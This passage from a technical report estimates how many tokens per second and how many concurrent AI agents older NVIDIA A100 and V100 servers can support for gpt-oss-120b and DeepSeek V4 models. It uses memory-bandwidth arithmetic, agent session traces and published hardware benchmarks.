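All these ceilings assume that the chips split both weights and caches evenly, so that no byte is read twice. Splitting the cache is harder for the DeepSeek models because their attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention layer) all share one set of cache entries. If the software divides the heads among eight chips, every chip has to read the whole cache. For V4 Flash at a batch of 256, this would lengthen the step from 10.8 to 17.5 milliseconds and cut the ceiling to about 14,600 tokens per second. For gpt-oss-120b, an operator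 could instead run eight separate copies, one per chip, to avoid communication between chips, but each copy would have only about 15 GB left for caches.

The A800 has the same ceilings as the A100 because it differs only in its links between chips. The 40 GB A100 has 24% less bandwidth, so its ceilings are 24% lower when the model and its caches fit in memory. Eight 40 GB A100s can hold V4 Flash, but V4 Pro would need three servers and fill almost all of their memory.

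### The same case on V100s

Eight 32 GB V100s, which can hold V4 Flash, have 7.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 1,000 TFLOPS of arithmetic. Each step reads as many bytes as on the A100 server, so the model's ceilings fall in proportion to bandwidth, to 44% of the A100 server's. With 30,000-token contexts, the ceilings are 440 tokens per second at a batch of 1, about 2,500 at 32 and 10,500 at 256. The last two rates equal 210 million and 910 million tokens a day.

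On paper, a V100 server can therefore produce many more tokens than its 8-bit arithmetic rating suggests. Reaching its ceiling for V4 Flash would require software that may not exist for a chip this old, and the A100 conversion would not run on a V100 unchanged.

Adding more chips can partly offset slow memory. Erdil calculated that a single user could get at most 105 tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. The speeds are close, but reaching them took 102 V100s, compared with 32 A100s and 24 H100s.

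### From ceiling to realistic output

Communication takes up most of each step at small batches. Erdil assumes the chips exchange results four times per layer. By his formula, each exchange takes about 9 microseconds within an eight-GPU server, and starting each calculation takes another 4. He applied these delays to the H100, and the A100's should be similar. V4 Flash has 43 layers, so its delays add up to 2.2 milliseconds per step. At a batch of 1, that is more than twice the time the server needs to fetch the weights. V4 Pro has more layers and has to communicate between servers, so its delays total 4.4 milliseconds.

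*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses the same bandwidth method for chips expected in 2027 but leaves out communication, which Dean judged would probably not change his results much. For an old server with a small batch, including communication would change the estimate a great deal.

Memory also runs below its rated speed. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet gives a memory efficiency of 95%, but that describes the memory itself and not a language model running on it. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its peak bandwidth and 70% of its peak arithmetic. Applying his 75%, together with his delays, to the A100 ceilings with 30,000-token contexts gives the following fractions:

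| Batch | Expected output as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16–28% |
| 32 | 58% |
| 256 | 65–70% |

Experiments on other chips broadly support this pattern. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested dense models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at a batch size of 1. The L4, a small card with slow memory, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. Faster memory shortens the fetching time but not the fixed delays, so the delays take up a larger share of each step. The A100's bandwidth lies between those of the L4 and H100. *Mind the Memory Gap* reports that, at larger batches, memory reads during decoding averaged 48–77% of the peak in four cases.

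A utilisation figure for a mixture-of-experts model is meaningful only if it counts just the weights that the server read. *MoE-CAP* (2025) proposes such a measure. The usual measure counts every weight, so a server running gpt-oss-120b for one user at 420 tokens per second would seem to read 65 GB per token, or 27 TB/s, far more than its memory can deliver.

Older chips may fall short of Erdil's figures. The software has to expand 4-bit weights before multiplying, and it may read the DeepSeek caches several times. V4 Flash's small experts are another problem, because each receives only six tokens on average at a batch of 256. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) cites a finding that some common programs use memory bandwidth poorly when few tokens reach each expert.

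An efficiency factor of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable central value for batches of 32 or more, with 0.25 to 0.7 as a plausible range. At a batch of 1, 0.2 is closer. These factors are judgements based on Erdil's model and on tests of other GPUs. The 0.5 gives the following output for a server that only decodes, again with 30,000-token contexts:

| Model | Tokens/day per server, batch of 32 | Tokens/day per server, batch of 256 | Tokens/s per chip, batch of 256 |
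|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 290 million | 520 million | 750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 240 million | 1.03 billion | 1,490 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60 million | 200 million | 300 |

The V4 Pro row divides the output of two servers equally between them, and the two share one batch.

### Writing more than one token per step

A server can exceed these ceilings if it generates several tokens per step. In speculative decoding, the main model checks several drafted tokens at once and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Erdil found that 70–90% of draft tokens were accepted for pairs of Llama models. At an 80% acceptance rate, a draft of five tokens yields 3.4 usable tokens per step on average.

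The five tokens need more experts than one token would. For V4 Flash at a batch of 32, the server would have to read 159 GB per step instead of 93 GB, so each step would take 70% longer. Output would still nearly double, before counting the time spent on drafting. At a batch of 256, the server reads almost all the experts anyway, and the ceiling could rise 2.7-fold because so much arithmetic capacity is unused.

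It is less clear whether real servers achieve this. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* notes that published measurements disagree on whether the technique speeds up such models. At a batch of 1, the extra experts seem to slow generation less than their size implies, since *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) found that a calculation based only on bytes of weights underestimated the technique's performance for every model tested. The central figures exclude speculative decoding, so they could be too low by a factor of about two for an operator who gets it to work well on A100s.

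### Reading the input

Arithmetic limits prefill, so the maximum rate is C / (2 × P). At Erdil's 70% of peak arithmetic, an A100 server can read about 170,000 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b and 67,000 with V4 Flash. Two servers together can read 36,000 with V4 Pro. Attention adds arithmetic that grows with the length of the context, about 40% more for a 30,000-token input to gpt-oss-120b.

For V4 Pro, the network between the two servers could also slow reading down. DeepSeek calculates that each GB/s of link bandwidth is enough for 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic, so an A100 at full speed needs about 51 GB/s. The links inside the server provide 300 GB/s in each direction, but the network cards in a typical A100 server provide only 25 GB/s per chip. About half the traffic crosses between the servers, so the cards would be at their limit.

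These reading speeds are high compared with the writing speeds, but agents also read far more than they write. Earlier turns can be loaded from the cache instead of being processed again, as in *AA-AgentPerf*, an Artificial Analysis benchmark that replays the work of coding agents.

Suppose an agent using V4 Flash sends a request with 30,000 input tokens and receives 400 output tokens. Writing the answer takes 34 milliseconds of the server's time at the realistic rate for a batch of 256, and reading the input takes 446 milliseconds if none of it is cached. The next table shows how the server's daily output changes with the share of input that is already cached.

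| Input already cached | New tokens to read | Reading time | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 446 ms | 72 million |
| 90% | 3,000 | 45 ms | 440 million |
| 95% | 1,500 | 22 ms | 620 million |
| 99% | 300 | 4 ms | 910 million |

Without a cache, the server generates only 7% as many tokens as it would if it spent all its time decoding. That reduces output more than any plausible change in the efficiency factor would. Even when 95% of input tokens come from the cache, the server spends two fifths of its time processing the rest.

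The times in the last two rows are probably too short. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* found that prefill with most of the input cached behaves more like decoding than ordinary prefill, because there are too few new tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. Software can recover some of the loss by processing the new tokens in the same step as other requests' decoding, when the server is reading the experts' weights anyway.

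Cached input also has to be stored between turns. DeepSeek keeps it on disk. Each layer needs the compressed entries as well as uncompressed entries for the last 128 tokens. Saving uncompressed entries for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. An operator can save none and recompute the ones needed when the agent returns, but for V4 Flash this means processing the last 5,504 tokens again, even if the entire input was nominally cached. That takes about 82 milliseconds, more than twice as long as writing the 400-token answer. Saving the uncompressed entries at regular intervals reduces the recomputation but takes more disk space.

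## How many agents can share one server?

The second equation uses a(s), the number of agents one chip can support at a target speed s. The agents' caches have to fit in GPU memory, and the server has to generate text fast enough for all of them. Both conditions depend on what agents do between model calls, so the calculation starts from recordings of real sessions.

### What recorded sessions look like

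SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark is made up of recorded Claude Code sessions. According to vLLM, the median session has 43 turns, and over 96% of the input can come from the cache. Subagents appear in 44% of the sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes a version of the data that leaves out requests above 256,000 tokens, which lowers the median input from 142,016 tokens to 88,768.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of coding sessions, collected from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. Across the 4,265 sessions, a model call had a median of about 119,000 tokens of cached input, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. The cache supplied 95.7% of all input, and most misses followed a long pause by the user. After a tool result, when the next call usually comes quickly, the cache supplied 97.5%. Most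 tool calls finished within a second, but the 4% that ran for over a minute took up 85% of all tool time.

Other agents have shorter contexts. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed four Microsoft services, including a research agent that searches company data. The research agent's median context grew from about 10,000 tokens at the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth, and 80% of its input came from the cache. It processed 52 tokens of context for every token it wrote, compared with 357 for Microsoft's coding agent.

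Office work can involve more turns than coding. Applied Compute, an AI company, reports an average of about 20 tool turns for its coding tasks and 41 for office work. The office work also had larger tool outputs and longer final answers, but the coding tasks had more extreme waiting times.

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) studied much smaller agents. They ran mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on a single 40 GB A100. When they used Wikipedia to answer questions, their inputs started at around 1,000 tokens and grew three- to fourfold. A Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds on average, while a click in a locally hosted web shop took 20 milliseconds.

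For open models of a more useful size, the best evidence comes from *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran two models with about 30 billion parameters inside Claude Code on five benchmarks. Contexts reached 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on average in software-engineering tasks. With the Qwen model, they reached 64,000 to 65,000 in terminal tasks and 53,000 to 55,000 in general-assistant tasks.

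| Recordings | Context | Input from cache | Model's share of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, coding | 142,000 (median) | over 96% | not given |
| Zhu and colleagues, coding | 119,000 (median) | 95.7% | 41% |
| Arya and colleagues, research | 10,000 rising to 68,000 | 80% | not given |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 69,000–80,000 in software tasks | 85–99.5% | 71–98% |
| Kim and colleagues, small agents | 1,000 rising to 3,000–4,000 in question answering | not given | 69% |

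The worked example below uses 60,000 tokens, which is short for a commercial coding agent but typical of the open models that Yuan and colleagues tested. The example also has to stay well below SemiAnalysis' median because gpt-oss-120b accepts at most 131,072 tokens.

### The generating share depends on speed

The last column of the table is close to the generating share, and it ranges from 41% to 98%. Tools explain part of the spread, since a web search takes longer than reading a file. The speed of the model matters too. A slow model spends longer on the same reply, while the tests it has asked for take as long as they would with a fast one. If a reply has o tokens, the model writes s tokens per second and the tools then take t seconds:

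Generating share = (o / s) / (o / s + t)

The formula needs averages, because rare long replies and long waits account for much of the total time. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a model call produced an average of 523 tokens in 11.5 seconds, or about 45 tokens per second, and the tools that followed took an average of 16.8 seconds. Generating text therefore took 41% of the combined time, which is the generating share in the table. For the same agents, that share would be 34% at 60 tokens per second, 61% at 20 and 86% at 5.

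These figures leave out the time an agent spends waiting for a person. With that time included, the model was working for only 3.3% of the average session in *TraceLab*, because developers left sessions open for hours or days. An agent that runs without supervision has no such pauses, so using 3.3% would overstate how many of these agents can share a server.

Kim and colleagues measured how much more work a server completes when it runs other tasks while an agent waits for its tools. Their A100 completed 0.10 question-answering tasks per second when it handled one at a time. With many in progress, it completed 2.6 per second, though each task took about twice as long. Multiplying the rate by the time per task gives about 50 agents in progress on one chip. The same calculation gives about 13 for the shopping agents, whose tools respond almost instantly and leave the chip little idle time for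 other tasks.

### Two ceilings

The first ceiling is the number of sessions whose caches fit in memory:

Sessions = (GPU memory − weights − overhead) / (cache per token × context length)

All open sessions count here, including those that are waiting for a tool, because their caches stay in place. The second ceiling comes from the speed target, and only agents that are generating count towards it:

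Agents = largest batch that meets the speed target / generating share

The lower of the two results is the number of agents the server can carry.

The context length in the first formula is the average over all open sessions. On a server with hundreds of sessions at different stages, this average stays fairly steady because long and short contexts offset each other. On a chip with room for only four sessions, the average can vary much more, so the operator has to leave space for several of them to be long at once.

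Each subagent counts separately. A session with four active subagents can occupy five caches, although they may share the part of the context they have in common.

### Memory for gpt-oss-120b

A quick calculation for gpt-oss-120b at 60,000 tokens gives about 4 sessions per GPU if each GPU runs its own copy of the model, and about 30 per GPU if eight GPUs share one copy. Readers can check this using OpenAI's model card. At the 37 kilobytes per token used in the throughput calculation, a 60,000-token session takes 2.2 GB. The 18 layers with a short attention window add about 5 MB per session, regardless of context length.

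The weights take 65.3 GB. Overhead, meaning the serving program and its working space, is a judgement, and 5 GB per GPU is a reasonable figure. With a separate copy on each chip, the formula gives:

(80 − 65.3 − 5) / 2.2 = 4 sessions per GPU, or 32 per server

With one copy spread over eight chips, it gives:

(640 − 65.3 − 40) / 2.2 = 241 sessions per server, or 30 per GPU

The quick calculation was therefore right, but only because it left out those 18 layers. Counting all 36 layers would halve the results to 2 and 15. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) treats the design the same way. In its simulation of a much larger model built on the gpt-oss pattern, removing the short windows doubled the part of the attention time that grows with context.

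Running a separate copy of the model on each GPU supports few sessions because eight identical sets of weights fill most of the server's memory. Sharing each copy between two GPUs removes most of this loss and gives 19 sessions per GPU, while sharing it among four gives 26. An operator with a few loose A100s could therefore get well over half the benefit of a full server by connecting them in pairs. The model also splits evenly across eight GPUs because every layer stores eight sets of keys and values, so each GPU can hold one.

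The figure for separate copies is sensitive to small errors because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If the chip's "80 GB" means binary gigabytes, as is usual for memory, the chip has 86 decimal GB, and the figure rises from 4 sessions to 7. The figure for a shared copy rises only from 30 to 33. Eight 40 GB A100s could hold 96 sessions with a shared copy, or 12 per GPU, but none with separate copies.

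The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Arya and colleagues couldn't disclose the design of Microsoft's models, so they converted tokens to bytes using the layout of Llama 2 70B, an older open model that needs 328 kilobytes per token. On that basis, the largest 1% of research sessions would each need more memory than an H100 has. The same contexts would take a ninth of the memory with gpt-oss-120b.

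### Speed targets of 5, 20 and 60 tokens per second

At 20 tokens per second, each decoding step can take up to 50 milliseconds. With the efficiency factor of 0.5 from the throughput calculation, eight A100s can read 408 GB from memory in that time. The weights account for 64 GB, since a large batch uses nearly all the experts. The remaining 344 GB is enough for 155 caches of 2.2 GB each. If 61% of agents are generating at any given time, a batch of 155 corresponds to 254 agents.

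Reading new input also takes server time. If 97.5% of a 60,000-token request comes from the cache, 1,500 tokens are new. Each new token attends to the whole context, which nearly triples the arithmetic per token, and reading all 1,500 takes about 24 milliseconds. An agent at this speed sends a request every 43 seconds, so reading for 200 agents takes up about a ninth of the server's time. That lowers the speed ceiling from 254 agents to 218.

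| Speed target (tokens/s) | Largest batch | Generating share | Speed ceiling, writing only | Speed ceiling with reading | Memory ceiling | Agents per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 706 | 86% | 820 | 700 | 241 | 30 |
| 20 | 155 | 61% | 254 | 218 | 241 | 27 |
| 60 | 40 | 34% | 117 | 103 | 241 | 13 |

Speed limits how many agents can share the server if each must run at 60 tokens per second. If 5 tokens per second is enough, the limit is memory, which has room for 241 agents running at about 18 tokens per second each. Accepting speeds below that wouldn't let more agents fit unless the operator stored their caches elsewhere.

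With separate copies, each GPU supports 4 agents in all three rows. With so few agents on a chip, usually only one or two are writing at once, and each gets more than 60 tokens per second. So even at the highest target, a shared copy supports about three times as many agents.

When agents run more slowly, more of them can share the server, but its total output grows less than their number. The server generates about 2,100 tokens per second in total at the 60-token target and 2,650 at the 20-token target, so twice as many agents produce only a quarter more text. This is because the agents' contexts are long. At a batch of 155, caches make up more than four fifths of the bytes the server reads.

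Running more agents than a server's memory can hold reduces its total output. Yuan and colleagues ran terminal tasks with the Qwen model on two H100s. With 15 agents, 99% of the input came from the cache, and the server generated 30 tokens per second for each request. With 20 agents, the caches no longer fit in memory, and the server kept deleting caches it would soon need. Only 17% of the input then came from the cache, and the speed fell to 17 tokens per second. Assuming the same share of agents was generating text, total output fell by about a quarter. With 25 agents, the speed fell to 10 tokens per second per request.

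### The two DeepSeek models

DeepSeek's compressed caches change the result considerably. V4 Pro needs about 10 kilobytes per token, and V4 Flash, which has the same cache design but fewer layers, needs about 7. A 60,000-token session takes 0.6 GB on V4 Pro and 0.4 GB on V4 Flash. The next table repeats the calculation for both models, with the same generating shares and allowance for new input. It assumes the software splits weights and caches evenly among the chips.

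| Agents per GPU at | 5 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 127 | 111 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (two servers) | 29 | 9 | 3 |

V4 Flash can serve four times as many agents as gpt-oss-120b at the two lower speeds. Its advantage nearly disappears at 60 tokens per second, where each step is so short that fetching the experts takes up most of it. At 20 tokens per second, the V4 Flash server would spend nearly half its time reading new input, so the number of agents it can serve also depends heavily on the cache hit rate.

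The even split is optimistic for these models. If the software divides the attention heads among the chips and each chip keeps a full copy of the cache, memory holds only 16 sessions per GPU for V4 Flash and about 3 for V4 Pro.

For most DeepSeek V4 setups, vLLM instead assigns each request and its cache to one GPU and splits only the experts across GPUs, so every GPU needs a full copy of the other weights. For V4 Flash, these take 13 GB, which leaves room for about 105 sessions per GPU. Each GPU also has to read those 13 GB at every step, which cuts the number of agents that can run at 20 tokens per second from 111 to about 70. For V4 Pro, they take 50 GB and each GPU's share of the experts takes another 51 GB, so this arrangement doesn't fit on two A100 servers.

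### If nobody is waiting for the answer

A person watching an agent work will notice whether it writes 5 or 60 tokens per second, but speed may hardly matter for an agent that works alone for a week. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the limit for interactive use at a wait of 5 to 10 seconds for the first token, and notes that very high throughput with poor latency still suits batch processing and very long-running agents.

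An operator without users to satisfy can queue tasks and start a new one whenever an agent finishes. The queue doesn't change how many agents run at once, but it keeps the server full around the clock. It also lets the operator choose the speed target for convenience. A hundred tasks at 60 tokens per second finish sooner than two hundred at 20, and the second arrangement completes only about a quarter more work per day.

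To run more agents than GPU memory can hold, the operator has to move idle caches elsewhere. Usually, much of the cache is idle. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 workloads and found that, with 100 sessions open, paused sessions held between 27% and 96% of the cache that belonged to individual sessions, depending on the workload. The averages in *TraceLab* imply that for every cache in active use, about one and a half more are idle while their sessions wait for a tool.

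Ordinary server memory is the obvious place to store the caches. A 2.2 GB cache spread over eight GPUs is 0.28 GB per chip, which takes roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds to move at 25 GB/s, depending on whether chips share a connection. Recomputing the same cache would take the whole server about 0.65 seconds, four times as long as writing the average reply. Quilici and colleagues describe a test on DeepSeek V4 in which moving caches to server memory raised output by 82% compared with recomputing them.

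With enough server memory, the eight A100s could run about 660 agents (83 per GPU) on gpt-oss-120b at an average of 5 tokens per second. That is 2.7 times as many agents as fit in GPU memory, but total output would be only about 5% higher, at 2,850 tokens per second. Up to 241 agents would write at any moment, while the rest would wait for a tool or their turn.

Server memory then sets the limit. According to Quilici and colleagues, such systems typically keep a copy of every GPU cache in server memory too, so they work best with 1.5 to 3 times as much server memory as GPU memory for caches. Here that means 0.8 to 1.6 TB, and 660 agents would need nearly 1.5 TB. For a larger model, Kim and colleagues used a Google Cloud machine with eight 40 GB A100s and 680 GB of server memory. That is enough memory for about 300 sessions, only 60 more than fit on eight 80 GB chips without storing caches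 in server memory.

Operators can save memory by deleting caches that are unlikely to be used again. For Microsoft's research sessions, Arya and colleagues calculated that deleting every cache after an hour without use would reduce peak memory demand by a factor of 3.6, while raising the share of calls that had to recompute their context only from 4.1% to 4.5%. However, people caused most of the long gaps in those sessions, so an operator of unsupervised agents would gain less.

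Compression could help such an operator more. Arya and colleagues also simulated a server with a tenth of the memory it needed for all its caches. When the server deleted the least recently used caches, it had to recompute for 63% of calls. Keeping those caches as 4-bit copies reduced this to 14%. Deleting caches with perfect knowledge of which ones the agents would need next only reduced it to 31%. The 4-bit copies lose some precision, which could affect the model's answers.

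A server with eight A100s and 1.5 TB of memory can therefore run either 103 or 660 agents, while its total output varies only between 180 and 250 million tokens a day. The number of concurrent agents is not very informative unless it is given with the speed at which they run.

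## What do measurements on real hardware show?

Most of the figures so far for agents per GPU come from a calculation that assumes a server achieves half its rated memory bandwidth and the software splits models and caches well. Several groups have run agent workloads on real servers with Nvidia chips from generations after the A100. Their results can be used to check the calculation and as a starting point for estimating what an A100 could do.

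### AA-AgentPerf

Artificial Analysis built its benchmark by recording three open models as they fixed issues in public code repositories. Each simulated agent replays these recordings and pauses after every tool call for as long as a real tool might take. The median pause is about one second, and the longest is five. The average input is about 27,000 tokens, far shorter than in SemiAnalysis' recordings, and Artificial Analysis reports a median output of only about 150 tokens.

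Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the original method for finding the largest number of agents a system could serve. The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then narrowed down the maximum. In the lowest tier for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests had to run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% had to receive their first token within 10 seconds. The two higher tiers required 60 and 180 tokens per second.

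Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the main results, apparently for the lowest tier. A GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, served 57.5 agents, while an H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, served 1.4. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents per GPU, but 24 times as many per megawatt (61,400 against 2,600) because it draws more power.

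Some of this difference comes from tuning. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration. Artificial Analysis built the H200 configuration itself and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

At 1.4 agents per GPU, a server with eight H200s supports about 11 agents, while the method used for the A100s would give about 100. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, and its share of the V4 Pro weights plus 5 GB of overhead leaves about 28 GB free. A session of 27,000 tokens needs 0.27 GB, so about 100 sessions fit even if every chip stores a full copy of every cache. At half the rated bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s per chip, 100 sessions generating text at once would each get about 25 tokens per second.

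The measured number is a ninth of that. The calculation uses average speeds, whereas the benchmark's targets apply to the slower requests, and the model was less than two months old when the results came out. Memory doesn't seem to have limited the GB300 either, since 57.5 average agents at the same cache size need about 16 GB of its 288 GB.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the test. According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test now runs fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against the speed of each request, so it no longer reports a maximum number of agents per tier. Throughput now includes input tokens, even cached ones, so it can't be used as r in the first equation. The June announcement promised results for gpt-oss-120b, but the current method lists settings only for six other models.

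### AgentX on the H100 and H200

AgentX replays SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions with their original timing. It doesn't regularly cover Nvidia data-centre chips older than the H200, though Quilici and colleagues give one comparison with the H100.

Eight B300s ran 384 sessions of the August release of V4 Pro, and eight B200s ran 196. Both are Blackwell chips, but the B300 has 50% more memory. The H200 could serve the same model to a few users at a cost per token close to the B200's. With many users, it ran short of memory, and moving caches to server memory caused unreasonable delays.

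These tests also give a rough check on the size of DeepSeek's cache. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens and the B200 server for about 22 million. Eight B300s have roughly 768 GB more memory than eight B200s, so each extra token took up about 37 kilobytes, compared with the estimate of 10 kilobytes used so far for V4 Pro. Some of the difference could be memory that the software reserves for other purposes, or uncompressed entries it saves to resume a session. The compressed cache appears to save much less memory in practice than estimated.

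The gap between old and new chips is widest for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a B300 delivers a total of 5,944 tokens per second and an H200 delivers 70, when each user gets 52 tokens per second. These totals almost certainly include cached input, because otherwise each B300 would be generating text for more than 100 users at once.

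The H200 figure is also 70 at speeds of 102 and 152 tokens per second, which suggests it comes from a single test with few users. The B300's lead falls from 85-fold to 30-fold over the same range. Quilici and colleagues add that Kimi K3 needs specially written software to run well on Hopper chips, and that neither NVIDIA nor vLLM's developers have made this a priority.

The gap between newer and older GPUs seems to be smaller for smaller models. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack delivers up to 80 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on Kimi K3 and up to 15 times on V4 Pro. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 had 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. Performance per dollar isn't equivalent to throughput per megawatt, but all three results are consistent with older chips doing worst on models that barely fit in their memory.

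### Agents that have to solve the task

AgentX measures server performance but doesn't check whether an agent fixed the bug. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, covers both. imec ran 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming problems, on several servers with Claude Code directing the models. The last column in the table below is calculated from the previous two columns and the number of GPUs.

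| Model | Hardware | Tasks solved | Time for all 64 | Solved per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 H200 | 37.1% | 28 minutes | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 H200s | 41.9% | 31 minutes | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 B200s | 63.3% | 101 minutes | 3 |

Anthropic's Opus 4.8, accessed through the company's paid service, solved 62.5% of the tasks. The smallest model solved by far the most tasks per GPU-hour, but many of the tasks it failed may be too hard for it, and running more copies wouldn't help with those. The number of agents is a poor guide to how much work they can do unless we also know which model they run.

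The Qwen and V4 Flash servers could each handle 32 sessions comfortably. With eight sessions, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was already three times slower than Claude Code, and its server could run 24 at most. After Kimi K3 came out, the team tested it on eight B300s. The server handled 16 sessions and solved 86.4% of the tasks, though the team cautions that the tasks may have been in the model's training data.

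V4 Flash is the most useful of these models for estimating what older chips can do, because it is one of the three reference models. Running it, the four H200s generated 1,381 output tokens per second with 32 sessions and 1,717 with 64. Beyond 64 sessions, output collapsed. imec attributes this to the limited room for caches and to vLLM's default settings, including how it divides time between reading and writing.

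The bandwidth formula gives these four chips a ceiling of about 6,600 tokens per second at a batch size of 32 and 9,300 at 64. Measured output was 21% and 18% of those ceilings. The central efficiency factor of 0.5 applied only to writing, while imec's server also had to read input, and at any moment some of its sessions were waiting for tools or running tests. But the server also used speculative decoding, which should have raised its output. An efficiency factor of about 0.2 is fair for an agent server with little tuning.

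### Why one test finds 3 agents per GPU and another more than 50

Two more tests extend the range. In one, described in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the storage company WEKA and the cloud firm Nebius ran 512 sessions of V4 Pro on eight B300s. At the other extreme, Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that a pair of B200 servers, as first configured, could safely run only two agents. With four or eight agents, the caches filled almost all the available memory and work stopped.

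| Test | Model | Hardware | Sessions per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEKA and Nebius | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 B300s | 64 |
| Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 rack | 57.5 |
| Quilici and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 B300s | 48 |
| imec | Qwen3.6-35B | 1 H200 | 32 |
| Quilici and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 B200s | 25 |
| imec | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 H200s | 16 |
| imec | GLM-5.2 | 8 B200s | 3 |
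| Artificial Analysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 1.4 |
| Umans | Kimi K3 | 16 B200s | 0.1 |

The chip explains only a small part of this range. Eight B300s ran 512 sessions in one test and 16 in another. The first test used V4 Pro, whose compressed cache takes up little memory. The second used Kimi K3, whose weights are too large to fit on a server with eight B200s and leave much less room for caches on the B300s.

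Context length can have an equally large effect. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports tests of GLM-5.2 on 24 B300s at an average speed of at least 50 tokens per second per request. The chips handled about 700 requests at once with inputs of 8,000 tokens, 300 with 16,000 and 25 with 256,000. Each GPU therefore handled about 29 requests at 8,000 tokens and about one at 256,000.

These engineers had also tuned their servers to meet a target. imec mostly used recommended settings, and it suspects that speculative decoding, which helps when there are few users, slowed GLM-5.2 down when there were many. imec's agents also had to read long, growing contexts. These differences could account for most of the gap between imec's 3 sessions per B200 and vLLM's 12 to 29 requests per B300 at the shorter input lengths.

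The server in the WEKA and Nebius test had the highest count, 512 open sessions, but served them badly without added storage. GPU memory was too small for all 512 caches, and 60% of the text the server read was text it had already processed. Only 44% of successful requests received a first token within five seconds. With the same number of sessions open, adding shared solid-state storage for the caches raised that share to 97% and multiplied output by 3.7.

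Fast links between many GPUs help too. According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has 1.9 times the agent-serving capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though the two chips have the same basic design.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

That estimate comes from an index that rates chips by how much agent work they can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index models the same agent workloads on every system and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. Using the same workloads avoids much of the confusion in the table above, but the index is still a model, and its results depend on the workloads it assumes.

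In related work on worldwide serving capacity, Epoch AI modelled the time for reading and writing separately, included speculative decoding, and calibrated the model with SemiAnalysis' measurements. The same approach would suit the A100 if someone had a few measurements to calibrate it with.

The index rates a GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for agent work, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100's. In AA-AgentPerf, a GB300 served 41 times as many agents as an H200. An H200 should do at least as well as an H100, so this gap suggests that the H200 performed well below its potential in that test. At a ratio of 25, each H200 would have served 2.3 agents instead of 1.4.

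By its specifications, an A100 equals 0.32 to 0.61 of an H100, or 1.3–2.4% of a GB300 on the index's scale. The central estimate of 1.38 million working A100s and A800s would equal 18,000 to 34,000 GB300s. For small models with short contexts, the older chips should compare much better.

The index also implies that agent-serving capacity is growing faster than arithmetic capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the corresponding growth in 8-bit arithmetic is 2.6-fold. The two rates can differ because the newest chips provide about ten times as much agent-serving capacity per unit of arithmetic as the H100.

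As a simplified example, suppose that GB300 racks held 38% of the world's arithmetic capacity at the start of the year, H100s held the rest, and buyers added only GB300 racks. If total arithmetic capacity then grew 2.6-fold, agent-serving capacity would grow 4.6-fold. The real mix includes many other chips, but the mechanism is the same. The older fleet's share of the world's agent-serving capacity is therefore smaller than its share of arithmetic capacity, and is shrinking faster.

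### What software alone has changed

Results on the same chip also improve over time. AIwire (2025) reports that the H100's throughput on Llama 2 70B in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, rose 1.5-fold in a year. The H100 had been on sale for more than a year before that period began, so most of the easy improvements had probably already happened.

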